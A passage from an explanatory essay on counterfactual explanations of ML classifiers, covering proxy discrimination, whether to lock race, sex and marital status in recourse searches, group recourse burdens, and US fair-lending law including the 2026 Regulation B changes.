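| None | 24.2% | 7.3% | 86.28% |
| Sex | 24.2% | 7.1% | 86.23% |
| Sex and marital status | 23.6% | 6.8% | 86.30% |

The result in the last row is less surprising given that the model still had the relationship column, where "Husband" indicates both that a person is married and that he is a man. Removing one proxy has little effect when another carries the same information.

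Removing the proxy did work on records of young offenders in Catalonia, where the method identified national group as a proxy for being a foreigner. Removing national group cut the gap in favorable predictions from 11.9 percentage points to 1.0, while accuracy fell from 72.4% to 70.8%.

### How "be married" can hide a difference between the sexes

Suppose an unaware model predicts a high income for married people and a low income for everyone else. If 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are married, the model predicts a high income for 60% of the men and 20% of the women.

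All 40 unmarried men and all 80 unmarried women get the same explanation, "had you been married, the prediction would have been high". The explanation is true and minimal, but a woman who reads it learns nothing about the gap between men's and women's predictions, because that gap depends on how many people of each sex get the explanation.

PreCoF doesn't detect the gap either. Changing marital status to married would be enough to raise the prediction for 100% of both the women and the men with low predictions, so the difference is zero. The method compares only people with low predictions and doesn't account for how many there are in each group. Its results should therefore be read alongside the overall rates, which Goethals and colleagues do report.

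The paper describes other limits. The method tries only one change at a time, so it finds no counterfactual for a person whose prediction would take two changes to reverse. In a criminal-justice dataset, every feature appeared more often in the explanations of people who weren't African-American. Those in this group with unfavorable predictions were closer to the model's decision boundary, so a single change was more often enough. The method also needs large groups, so the paper leaves out the German credit dataset.

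Whether PreCoF detects a proxy also depends on the decision threshold. In another test, Goethals and colleagues assigned bank customers a sex at random and planted a proxy for it in the data. The proxy had a large effect on the model's scores but never moved anyone across the threshold of 0.5, so PreCoF didn't report it. With a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8, PreCoF ranked the proxy first. A method that divides each score among the features detected the proxy without changing the threshold.

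### Guessing a person's sex from the counterfactual

Cornacchia and colleagues look for proxies with the classifier that guesses sex. Their audit has four steps.

1. Train the income model without the protected attribute.
2. Train a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from the same features.
3. For each person with a low prediction, generate counterfactuals that get a high one.
4. Run the second classifier on these counterfactuals and count how often its guess changes.

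If the second classifier correctly classifies a woman but classifies 80 of her 100 counterfactuals as men, her score is 80%. The audit then compares the average scores of women and men. This audit would catch the marriage rule. Three quarters of the married people in that example are men and two thirds of the unmarried people are women, so the second classifier would guess "male" for anyone married and "female" for anyone else. It would therefore classify the counterfactual of every woman with a low prediction as "male".

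For Adult, DiCE generated 100 counterfactuals per person. With seven ordinary types of model, 77% to 81% of women's counterfactuals changed the guess to "male", while only 7% to 10% of men's changed it to "female". A different search, which picks counterfactuals from the real people in the dataset, gave 84% to 86% for women and 7% to 9% for men.

These figures are weaker evidence of discrimination than they appear. Cornacchia and colleagues' summary of the dataset implies that about 85% of the high earners in Adult are men. Picking a high earner at random for each woman, without using the model, would therefore produce a man about 85% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate for counterfactuals drawn from real people. A high rate may show only that most high earners in the dataset are men, which any accurate income model will reflect.

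Other measures of fairness don't track the audit's results closely either. In the version of Adult with only six features, a neural network had the largest difference between women and men on this audit, at 92 percentage points, but the smallest difference in how often it recognized real high earners of each sex, at under 2 points. The audit's result can also depend heavily on how it searches for counterfactuals. One model with built-in fairness constraints had a difference of 8 points when the counterfactuals were invented and 54 points when they were real people.

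The paper describes a changed guess both as a demonstration of bias and as a "warning sign". The second, weaker description is correct. In *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning*, a longer account of the method, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) write that the model in a similar case "may still be biased". *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) presents the approach as an additional tool for confirming and measuring bias.

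The audit can also suggest which features are proxies, by correlating the change in each feature with the change in the estimated probability of being male across the counterfactuals. In the six-feature version of Adult, longer hours (0.57) and more education (0.54) went with a higher probability of being male, and a clerical job (−0.52) with a lower one. These are reasonable features for an income model to use. The correlations show that hours and education carry information about sex, but they don't settle whether the model should ignore them.

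### Explanations that apply only to men

Sonna and Grastien use abductive explanations, not counterfactuals. An abductive explanation lists facts about a person that guarantee the result whatever the person's other features are, and includes no fact that isn't needed for that guarantee. You can find one by starting with every fact about the person and dropping them one at a time, putting a fact back if someone who shares only the remaining facts could get a different result.

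Sonna and Grastien's example is a small neural network trained on a simplified version of the German credit dataset, with ten yes-or-no features. It rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk. The explanation for this rating consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his wish for car credit and his being single. It doesn't include his sex, but they report that the data contain no single woman who wants credit for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men. They count this as proxy discrimination.

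Formally, a feature is a proxy if, in some context, its value determines the protected attribute when the context alone would not. For example, among people who want credit for a car, anyone who is single is a man. In Adult, "Husband" determines sex in any context. "Married" doesn't determine it alone, though it might in combination with other facts.

The definition is exact, but a single exception is enough to disqualify a proxy. The rule about single women is a pattern in one dataset, and the paper's appendix includes an exception to it, an applicant called Hawa whose coded record describes a single woman who wants credit for a car.

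Sonna and Grastien also prove that whenever the data contain a proxy in their sense, one can build two models that agree on every real person, even though flipping an input reveals bias in only one of them. The proof takes an unbiased model and changes its result for a single person who can't exist. In Adult, that person could be a female "Husband". Two models could give identical predictions for everyone in the file and differ only on her, so flipping a husband's sex would show bias in only one of them.

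They judge the decision about Yahya to be biased but fair. They look for a counterpart explanation that fits women with the same aptitude for repaying a loan, and find one with the same age, savings and loan length for women who aren't single. The model rates those women as good risks too. They conclude that fairness may sometimes require bias, because the same aptitude can show up differently in men and women. But the analyst has to supply the correspondence between groups, and the logic doesn't test whether a single man and a woman who isn't single really are equally likely to repay.

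### Whether the feature is a legitimate predictor

Goethals and colleagues say it is "not for us to decide" whether marital status is a reasonable explanation of the income gap. They want their method to start a discussion among policymakers and lawyers about each feature it finds.

Their data on Portuguese secondary-school pupils show why more computation wouldn't settle such a discussion. The model predicts who will score above average in Portuguese. Girls averaged 12.25 and boys 11.41, but a larger share of the girls attended the weaker of two schools. Without sex as an input, the model predicted an above-average score for 64.6% of the boys and only 53.1% of the girls. The method correctly identified school as the feature behind this gap.

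School predicts scores partly in its own right, since both boys and girls at the stronger school scored about two points higher than those at the weaker one. Yet relying on it lowers the predictions for girls, who do better than boys. The same model, with the same counterfactuals, might do girls little harm if a teacher used it to find pupils who need help, but a university that used it for admissions would turn away able girls because of where they went to school.

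Removing sex as an input widened the gap in favor of boys from 4.3 points to 11.5. The flip test had found three boys whose predictions would have improved if they had been girls, and no girls in the reverse position. So an auditor who looked only for counterfactuals that changed sex would have concluded that the model was biased against boys.

In data on law students, the law-school entrance exam score was the feature that stood out for non-white students. After race had been removed, also removing this score cut the gap in predicted bar-exam passes from 14.3 points to 7.5 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Whether to remove the score depends on whether the exam measures ability fairly, which can't be determined from a model trained on those scores.

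### Whether people notice a proxy

Goethals and colleagues warn that a developer can make explanations look fair when the model is not. Even honest explanations may fail if readers don't recognize a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with 350 people in the United States, recruited online.

Each participant judged whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time, with a biased model's predictions as a guide. The loans came from a real lending site, but the researchers invented the applicants' gender and made late repayment more common among women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw a university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

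Some participants also got explanations, which were bar charts showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had favored men. They also told some of the participants who saw applicants' universities which universities were associated with women.

Before this disclosure, explanations that showed gender made participants rate the model as much less fair, by 0.89 points on average, while explanations that showed the university had no clear effect on the ratings. Participants who saw gender still accepted 13 percentage points fewer women than participants without explanations, and those who saw the university accepted 7 points fewer. The acceptance of men didn't change significantly in either case.

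Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Those who saw universities but no explanations relied on their own ideas about which were good. Some who also saw explanations went by how the model treated them instead, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". Another participant half remembered that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

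These were bar charts, not counterfactuals, so the numbers may not carry over. A woman whose counterfactual changes her to "Husband" would almost certainly notice the connection with sex. "Married" seems more comparable to a college's name, because it is a plausible reason that doesn't indicate who benefits from it.

Among participants who had explanations and saw universities, learning about both the bias and the proxy, women's colleges, raised the acceptance of women by 10 points and lowered the fairness ratings. This mostly undid the harm from the explanations. Participants who had both explanations and disclosures recognized the bias more often than those who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer.

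*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, by Wang, Liang and Yin, reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on bids for rental housing. According to Goyal and colleagues, the experiment found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they lost access to the model. In Goyal and colleagues' own study, one participant who knew about the bias still deferred to the model, reasoning that if it was discriminating "it probably has a good reason to".

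## Should race, sex and marital status be allowed to change?

Whether these features should be allowed to change depends on what the counterfactual is for. Advice should leave race and sex as they are, because nobody can act on advice to change them, but a check for discrimination has to let them change. Most of the dispute is about explanations meant to do both. Marital status is a problem even for advice, because people can change it but a lender shouldn't tell them to.

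### The case for locking

Researchers who build recourse software usually lock protected attributes so that the search can't change them, mainly because a person can't use a result that does. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu built this limit into the idea of "actionable recourse" in 2019. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), actionable recourse covers only changes that a person can realistically make.

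Such a counterfactual also reads badly as advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the goal of counterfactual explanations as giving people concrete steps towards a different outcome. Someone expecting steps will read "had you been married" as "get married", and may well take "had you been white" as an insult, even if it describes the model accurately.

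Explanations are kept short to avoid overwhelming the reader, so a useless change also takes the place of a useful one. Of DiCE's four counterfactuals for the single woman of 22, only one, in which she is self-employed and has a doctorate, keeps her race, sex and marital status. If all three attributes had been locked, DiCE would have had to look for three more counterfactuals that keep them. These might have required more changes, but she could at least have considered them.

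### How software locks a feature

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, in *CARLA*, present a software library for comparing eleven methods of generating counterfactuals. They write the basic search as

minimize c(x, x + δ) over all δ in A, subject to f(x + δ) > θ

Here x is the person's values, δ is a set of changes to them, c is the cost of those changes, f is the model's score and θ is the score needed for a good result. A contains every δ that the user allows. Locking race removes from A every δ that alters race. With fewer options, the nearest counterfactual either stays the same or gets farther away.

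Ustun and colleagues' method for linear models lets the user fix a feature, such as age, or let it change in only one direction, so that a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. In DiCE, the user can list the features that may vary, and by default all of them can. The gradient search described earlier starts a locked feature at the person's own value, not at a random one, and never changes it.

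Many other methods offer less control. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, four of the eleven methods can lock any feature, three can lock only two-valued features, and four, including Wachter and colleagues' original method, can't lock any. For the Adult dataset, they locked age, sex and race and counted how many of the three locks each method broke. On a neural network, Wachter and colleagues' method broke an average of 0.83 locks per counterfactual, and the worst method broke 1.82. Even the methods that support locking sometimes failed, averaging 0.17 broken locks for DiCE and 0.09 for Growing Spheres, a random search that moves outward from the person.

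Their list of locked features also omits Adult's relationship column, which they reduced to "Husband" and "Non-Husband". A counterfactual could therefore turn a woman into a husband without changing any locked feature. Locking sex properly requires accounting for the other columns that record it.

Some software lets locked features change when it can't find a counterfactual otherwise. *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic Counterfactuals (ONB-MACF)* (Pascual-Triana, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first searches with the locks in place. If it finds nothing, it relaxes another of its conditions, and if that also fails, it searches again without the locks. This makes it more likely that everyone gets an answer, but a person who wanted usable advice may receive a counterfactual that changes her sex.

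Pascual-Triana and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, marking sex, age and country as features that should not change. The method still changed a passenger's sex in 8 of 200 counterfactuals. NICE, an older method that copies values from similar real people with the other result, did so in 135, and Growing Spheres never did. The researchers score every such change as a violation, but they also write that protected features in a counterfactual can "explicitly point out classification bias", which would make the same change a finding about the model.

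### The case against locking

Women had priority for the Titanic's lifeboats, so a model that predicts survival probably relies heavily on sex. NICE changed sex in 135 cases, which fits that expectation. For the same network, Growing Spheres changed the fare and the number of parents or children aboard in all 200 cases, and the number of siblings or spouses in 199. A reader of those counterfactuals would conclude that survival depended on money and family, and would have no reason to think about sex.

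Locking race in a lending model can mislead people in the same way, with worse consequences. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen because they are easy to act on could conceal that a decision "largely hinged on immutable characteristics like race". Applicants might then believe the outcome was under their control.

They compare counterfactuals with "principal reasons", the explanations that US credit law requires. A principal reason is a feature that counted heavily against the applicant, whether or not the applicant can change it. A counterfactual can leave out such a feature because some other change would have been enough to reverse the decision. If the aim is to justify a decision, the features that nobody can change may be the ones to show.

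Barocas and colleagues also argue that an explanation that shows some features and withholds others gives power to whoever selects them. In their example, a lender deciding which interest rate to explain could tell a customer how to qualify for the rate most profitable to the lender, and the customer might never learn that a lower rate was available. Choosing which attributes to lock gives a lender similar power. Locking race ensures that none of the lender's counterfactuals will change race, and the lender has an obvious interest in that, even if its only stated aim is to give useful advice.

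In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) think explanations should aim first at understanding, and they reject the view that explanations a person can act on are ethically better. Wachter and colleagues hoped that one counterfactual could serve all three of their purposes, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that different purposes can require different counterfactuals. They imagine a model that rejects a 65-year-old's loan application. The model would approve it if the applicant were five to ten years younger, or if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. They suppose that age counted most in the decision and that changing it gives the nearer counterfactual.

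Software with age locked would return only the counterfactual about debt. That counterfactual is true, and the applicant might be able to make the change, but it leaves out the main reason for the rejection. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work that calls such output a recommendation rather than an explanation.

They also think it shifts responsibility. Suppose a fire spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer violated fire regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had lined the walls with fountains instead of furniture and books. The tenants could even follow this advice in their next apartment. But the explanation would still be absurd, because it makes the fire sound like the tenants' problem to fix and omits the violation that might entitle them to compensation.

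The comparison is a little unfair to lenders, because the landlord's building was already known to break the rules. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant is sometimes the one who should change something. But advice on how to satisfy a model assumes that the model is sound, and locking a feature removes some of the evidence that could show it isn't.

The 65-year-old may still prefer to hear about the debt. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, whom Sullivan and Kasirzadeh quote, defend recourse on the grounds that people need to know how to reverse decisions to plan their lives. That is a good reason to tell the applicant about the debt, but not to withhold the explanation about age. Planning may even require that explanation, because paying off $50,000 takes years and the applicant will be older by the end. The locked counterfactual holds age at 65, so a model that penalizes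 age could reject the same person again at 69 with the debt gone, which the applicant could foresee only by knowing that age mattered.

### "Get married"

Attributes are usually locked if a person can't change them. Marital status can change, and Pawelczyk and colleagues don't list it among the features they locked for Adult. A rule about direction, like the one for doctorates, could allow a change from never married to married and forbid the reverse. The remaining categories would need more rules, since a married person can also become divorced or widowed. Software that checked only whether a change was possible could recommend divorce or widowhood.

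"Get married" is bad advice because of its effect on the rest of a person's life. Barocas and colleagues point out that a change can make sense for getting a loan but not otherwise. In their example, a person who wants a new job for its better health insurance won't stay in the old one just to follow an explanation's recommendation of a longer employment record. Marriage is a much larger change and needs another person's consent, but DiCE's distance counts it the same as a change in type of employer.

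The advice could also fail to work as intended. Barocas and colleagues note that people can often change a feature's value in ways the decision-maker didn't have in mind, which is how they game a model. A couple could marry only on paper to qualify for a loan, and the marital status column would show the same value as for any other married couple. People who marry in earnest may also change their working hours or jobs, which could affect the prediction too.

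Permanently locking marital status would still withhold useful information from engaged applicants, who might want to know that applying after the wedding would change the result. But the lender would have to ask about applicants' private lives to find out who is engaged. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox" because respecting people's different circumstances requires the lender to intrude on their privacy. A reasonable compromise is to lock marital status by default and let applicants unlock it without giving a reason.

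Whether the model should penalize single people is a separate question. A single applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know that it does, so explanations used in an audit should let marital status change, even though explanations used as advice shouldn't.

### Do people make good use of recourse?

The argument so far has assumed that a counterfactual with the right attributes locked is good advice, but there is surprisingly little evidence for this. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, cite a survey of more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found that only 21% had been tested with users.

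Their own 2025 study included three experiments, each with 100 to 102 participants, who played career counselors helping college students whom a company had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a logistic regression determined who got in. Participants saw an explanation of the rejection and a schedule of courses for the next three semesters. They could choose up to four courses, each of which added one star. They earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could finish the courses sooner, because the students were short of money and at risk of eviction.

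The first experiment compared two explanations. The nearest counterfactual showed how many stars in each skill would have been enough. The "reason codes" listed the three most important skills in order, without numbers. Every participant worked with both. In some tasks, the schedule allowed the student to finish the recommended courses in two semesters. In others, following the explanation took three semesters, although another combination of courses took only two. Neither the model nor the software that generated the explanations was given the schedule.

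The later experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance and then with two counterfactuals shown side by side. The last two columns cover only the plans that got the student accepted.

| Experiment | Explanation | Students accepted | Semesters, suitable schedule | Semesters, unsuitable schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
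| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Showing participants one counterfactual got no more students accepted than showing them reason codes, a plain list of skills. When the counterfactual didn't fit the schedule, most participants followed it anyway and missed the faster route. Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate considerably, but had the same weakness when neither fitted the schedule. In the tasks where exactly one fitted, participants who saw two counterfactuals needed 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for those who saw reason codes. About three quarters of the participants in each experiment preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, so their preferences didn't reliably show which explanation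 helped them.

The study's features were skills, and students' race and sex played no part in the decision, so it can't show what happens when an explanation names a protected attribute. It does show the limits of locking features as a way to make advice useful. Locking handles facts that are fixed for everyone, but the schedule represents facts about one person's life that the software doesn't have. The reason codes probably helped because they ranked the skills by the model's weights, which showed participants something about how the model evaluated everyone. This gives some practical support to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who defend understanding mainly on ethical grounds.

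### Comparing groups

Locking also affects measurements of whether a model is harder on one group than another. A common measure is burden, the average distance between a group's members and their nearest counterfactuals, usually counting only members with bad results. If women's burden is higher than men's, women with bad results have to change more, on average, than men with bad results to get a good one.

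Suppose a model accepts an applicant when

2·white + income ≥ 4

where "white" is 1 or 0 and income comes in units that each add 1 to the distance. A Black applicant and a white applicant both have 1 unit of income. The Black applicant scores 1 and the white applicant scores 3, so the model rejects both. With race locked, the Black applicant needs 3 more units and the white applicant needs 1.

If race can change, and changing it adds 1 to the distance, the Black applicant's nearest counterfactual is white and has 1 more unit of income, at a distance of 2. The white applicant still needs 1 more unit of income.

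| | Race locked | Race free |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicant | 3 | 2 |
| White applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 2 | 1 |

The measured gap has halved, though neither the model nor the applicants have changed. If changing race adds r to the distance, the Black applicant's distance is the smaller of 3 and 1 + r, so the gap is the smaller of 2 and r. The gap disappears when r is 0. When r is above 2, the search does not change race, and the gap is the same as with race locked. When race is free to change, the result may therefore depend more on the value someone chose for r than on the model. A comparison of what different groups have to do should keep race locked.

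Even the locked figure can't show why the burdens differ. A second rule could ignore race and accept anyone with 4 units of income. A Black applicant with 1 unit would then need 3 more, and a white applicant with 3 units would need 1 more, just as before. In a related result mentioned in Popoola and Sheppard's survey, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that a counterfactually fair model can still impose unequal recourse burdens on different groups. Equal burdens don't prove that a model is fair either. Under the first rule, a Black applicant with 3 units and a white applicant with 1 unit both need 1 more, although the rule gives the white applicant 2 points for race.

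Shubham Sharma, Jette Henderson and Joydeep Ghosh introduced burden in 2020 with CERTIFAI, a system that generates counterfactuals and uses them to check models for bias. Popoola and Sheppard describe CERTIFAI's fairness measure differently, as the average distance between the counterfactuals of people in the same group. That would measure how consistent a group's explanations are rather than how far its members are from their counterfactuals. Under either description, the protected attribute sorts people into groups, but this doesn't settle whether the search may also change it.

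### Making recourse equal

Some researchers try to remove differences in burden as well as measure them. In 2019, Vivek Gupta and colleagues proposed doing this by changing the model. Artelt and Hammer (2022) report in *Explain it in the Same Way!* that Gupta's team added constraints on recourse to the training of one type of classifier, and for other types generated extra examples and retrained the model on them. The training procedure uses the protected attribute to identify which groups to equalize. Popoola and Sheppard report in their survey that the loss of accuracy was small.

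Artelt and Hammer change the explanations rather than the model. Their models don't receive the protected attribute, so no counterfactual can change it, and they use it only to divide people into two groups. Their method first finds everyone's nearest counterfactual and works out which group's counterfactuals are farther away on average. For each new person, from either group, it then draws a distance at random from that worse-off group and looks for a counterfactual that takes this distance into account. In the text, the penalty applies to counterfactuals farther away than the drawn distance, but in the formula it applies to nearer ones.

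The results fit the formula. On data about crime in US communities, grouped by race, the median costs under a logistic regression were 1.75 for one group and 1.20 for the other. Afterwards, they had risen to 2.06 and 1.91. The gap fell from 0.55 to 0.15 only because costs rose more for the group that had been better off.

In the example above, this would be like telling the white applicant to earn 3 more units when 1 is enough. The Black applicant gains nothing, the white applicant gets bad advice, and the model still gives points for race. The method would also hide the problem, because an auditor comparing the two groups' explanations would find them almost equally demanding.

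Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) take more care over this in *Fair Recourse for All*. To avoid "fairwashing", or using explanations to make an unfair model look fair, they first train the model under fairness constraints. After this training, the rate of high-income predictions on Adult differed by 6 percentage points between two racial groups. They then generate counterfactuals in which only capital gains, weekly hours and education may change. Race defines the groups, and it is locked along with every other feature, including sex, marital status and occupation.

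Their software uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error guided by rewards, to choose up to five actions, such as working a certain number of extra hours. The rewards favor two kinds of equality. Equal effectiveness means that roughly the same share of each group can get a good result from these actions. Equal choice means that the same number of actions works for each group. An action works for a group if it succeeds for more than 60% of the members who had bad results.

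On the Adult dataset, everyone in both groups could get a high-income prediction when the software optimized only for equal effectiveness and each person chose the easiest action that worked. When it optimized for equal choice, 97.5% of one group and 98.5% of the other could. These rates may depend heavily on capital gains, which hardly anyone with a low income can produce at will.

Success rates can also be equal when some people need much larger changes than others. If the model in the example offered everyone a single action, 3 more units of income, both applicants would succeed and the rates would match, although one of them needed only 1 unit. To catch this, Ezzeddine and colleagues also compare distances. On Adult under equal choice, the two groups' distances were nearly identical, which is good evidence that the advice is about equally demanding for both. But with race locked, the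 counterfactuals can't show whether race still affects some people's predictions, and a constraint on group averages doesn't rule that out.

### Two outputs

A natural proposal is to run the search twice, once with race, sex and marital status locked to produce recourse for the person, and once with them free to change to produce an audit of the model. This would separate recommendations about what to do from explanations of how a model relates inputs to outputs. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh report that Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues already make this distinction.

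The two runs are also worth comparing, because if the nearest counterfactual is closer with race free than with race locked, it must have changed race. Otherwise the locked search could have found it too. The earlier proof about minimal counterfactuals then shows that the model relies on race, at least for the altered person. In the example, freeing race cuts the Black applicant's distance from 3 to 2 under the rule that gives points for race but leaves it at 3 under the rule that ignores race, even though the two rules produced identical burdens with race locked.

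If the distances are equal, the auditor can't conclude anything, because the distance measure may have penalized changing race too heavily. DiCE and similar software also often miss the nearest counterfactual, so the audit would need input flips and the restoring test as well. An unaware model has no race column to change in the second run, so the auditor would have to look for proxies.

People will disagree about who should see the audit. If only the lender sees it, the lender is collecting evidence against itself and has a strong reason to stop. A regulator could use the audit to find patterns across thousands of applicants, but rejected applicants would still receive only the advice, which gives them nothing to contest. Showing the audit to applicants raises a problem that Barocas and colleagues discuss with multiple counterfactuals. Each one reveals a little more of the model, and firms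 are unlikely to adopt a method that eventually reveals all of it. This is a fair objection to publishing the whole audit, but it is weak when applicants are told only the findings about their own files, because those reveal very little of the model.

Deciding what to tell a rejected applicant is harder. Suppose she is Black and has 2 units of income, and she would be accepted if only her race were different or if she had 2 more units of income. If the lender knows both facts and mentions only the second, it is advising her to make up for its own discrimination by earning more. If it mentions both, she will ask why it doesn't correct the decision instead of advising her, which seems the right question.

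The applicant with 1 unit is easier to mislead. Changing only her race leaves her with 3 points, so the model still rejects her, and a lender could say that her race didn't affect the result. Her race didn't change the rejection, but it tripled the additional income she needs for approval. The lender could avoid misleading her by running the locked search twice, once on her real file and once on a copy that says "white", and telling her that she needs 3 more units while an applicant with the same file marked "white" would need 1.

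## What does the law require or forbid?

US law forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of their race, sex or marital status, but it doesn't require anyone to explain a decision with a counterfactual. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has accepted an explanation very similar to a counterfactual as one way to provide it. These laws apply to decisions about things like credit and jobs, so predicting incomes in the Adult dataset doesn't break them.

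### What US lenders may not use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first covered only discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. Fairness researchers often leave marital status off their lists of protected attributes, although ECOA has always covered it.

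The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, applies the Act through Regulation B. The official commentary, as amended in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as a variable, provided that it doesn't count old age against anyone, but allows no other protected attribute. A credit-scoring model with Adult's columns for race, sex and marital status would break this rule even if no one ran a counterfactual on it.

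A lender may ask about marital status to find out its legal position, for example whether a spouse has rights in the house that secures the loan, but it may not use the answer to judge whether the applicant is likely to repay.

### The reasons a lender must give

A lender that refuses a consumer's application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days, and must either give specific reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. These are the "principal reasons" that Barocas and colleagues compare with counterfactuals. Citing only the lender's internal standards or a score that was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and it may not leave out any principal reason. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

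The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Neither method looks for a change that would have reversed the decision. The lender also needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. An applicant can receive four lawful reasons without learning how close she came to approval. The 2026 amendments did not change these duties.

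### Collecting the data for an audit

Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. For an unsecured loan to one person, it also forbids questions about marital status, except where state law treats a couple's property as shared. Even when lenders may ask about marital status, they may offer only "married", "unmarried" and "separated" as answers. "Unmarried" includes both widowed and never-married applicants, whom the Adult dataset records separately. The CFPB regards an inquiry without a permitted purpose as direct evidence that the lender may have considered the attribute.

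Home loans are the main exception, because lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity, sex, marital status and age so that the government can monitor the lenders. The CFPB has set January 1, 2028 as the compliance date for a separate rule that will require lenders to collect data about small-business loan applications. Lenders may also collect protected attributes for a self-test, a study designed to check their own compliance.

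Card issuers and car lenders usually don't know their applicants' race. Many estimate it from names and addresses, and some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation.

An input flip avoids part of this problem, because an auditor can change the race column in an invented file without asking any real person's race. Comparing approval rates or burdens between groups still requires knowing which group real applicants belong to.

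### What became of the effects test

Regulation B used to recognize disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A lender could break the law, even unintentionally, through a neutral practice that fell more heavily on a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that couldn't reasonably be met in a less harmful way. The old commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men. The minimum would probably be lawful if income was related to creditworthiness for that kind of credit.

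In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026. The amended regulation states that ECOA doesn't provide for the effects test. The commentary treats neutral criteria as unlawful only when they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of protected characteristics.

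This is close to defining a proxy by intent, which fits lenders better than trained models. A model may learn that a joint bank account predicts repayment and so favor married people without anyone at the lender planning it. Under the old rule, the lender might have had to justify using the account, but now an unmarried applicant has to show that someone used it in order to favor married people.

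The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the statute. The Fair Housing Act forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to effects, while ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed attributes. Opponents reply that in 2015 the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's lending provision, which has no wording about effects either. The CFPB answers that a nearby exemption for appraisers would be pointless without such claims, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. A 1976 Senate report also supports the opponents, stating that courts may look at the effects of a creditor's practices, but the CFPB gives it little weight because Congress voted on the statute and not on the report.

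It is unclear which reading will prevail. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed the point without deciding it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organization that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second challenge.

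Federal enforcement against disparate impact has largely stopped. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about home loans, and Cooley notes that some state laws may allow them for other credit. But the Act protects "familial status", which means having children in the household, and doesn't mention marital status. An applicant harmed by a neutral practice that disfavors married people would have to rely on state law or argue that the practice also disadvantages one sex more than the other.

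### The but-for test and the input flip

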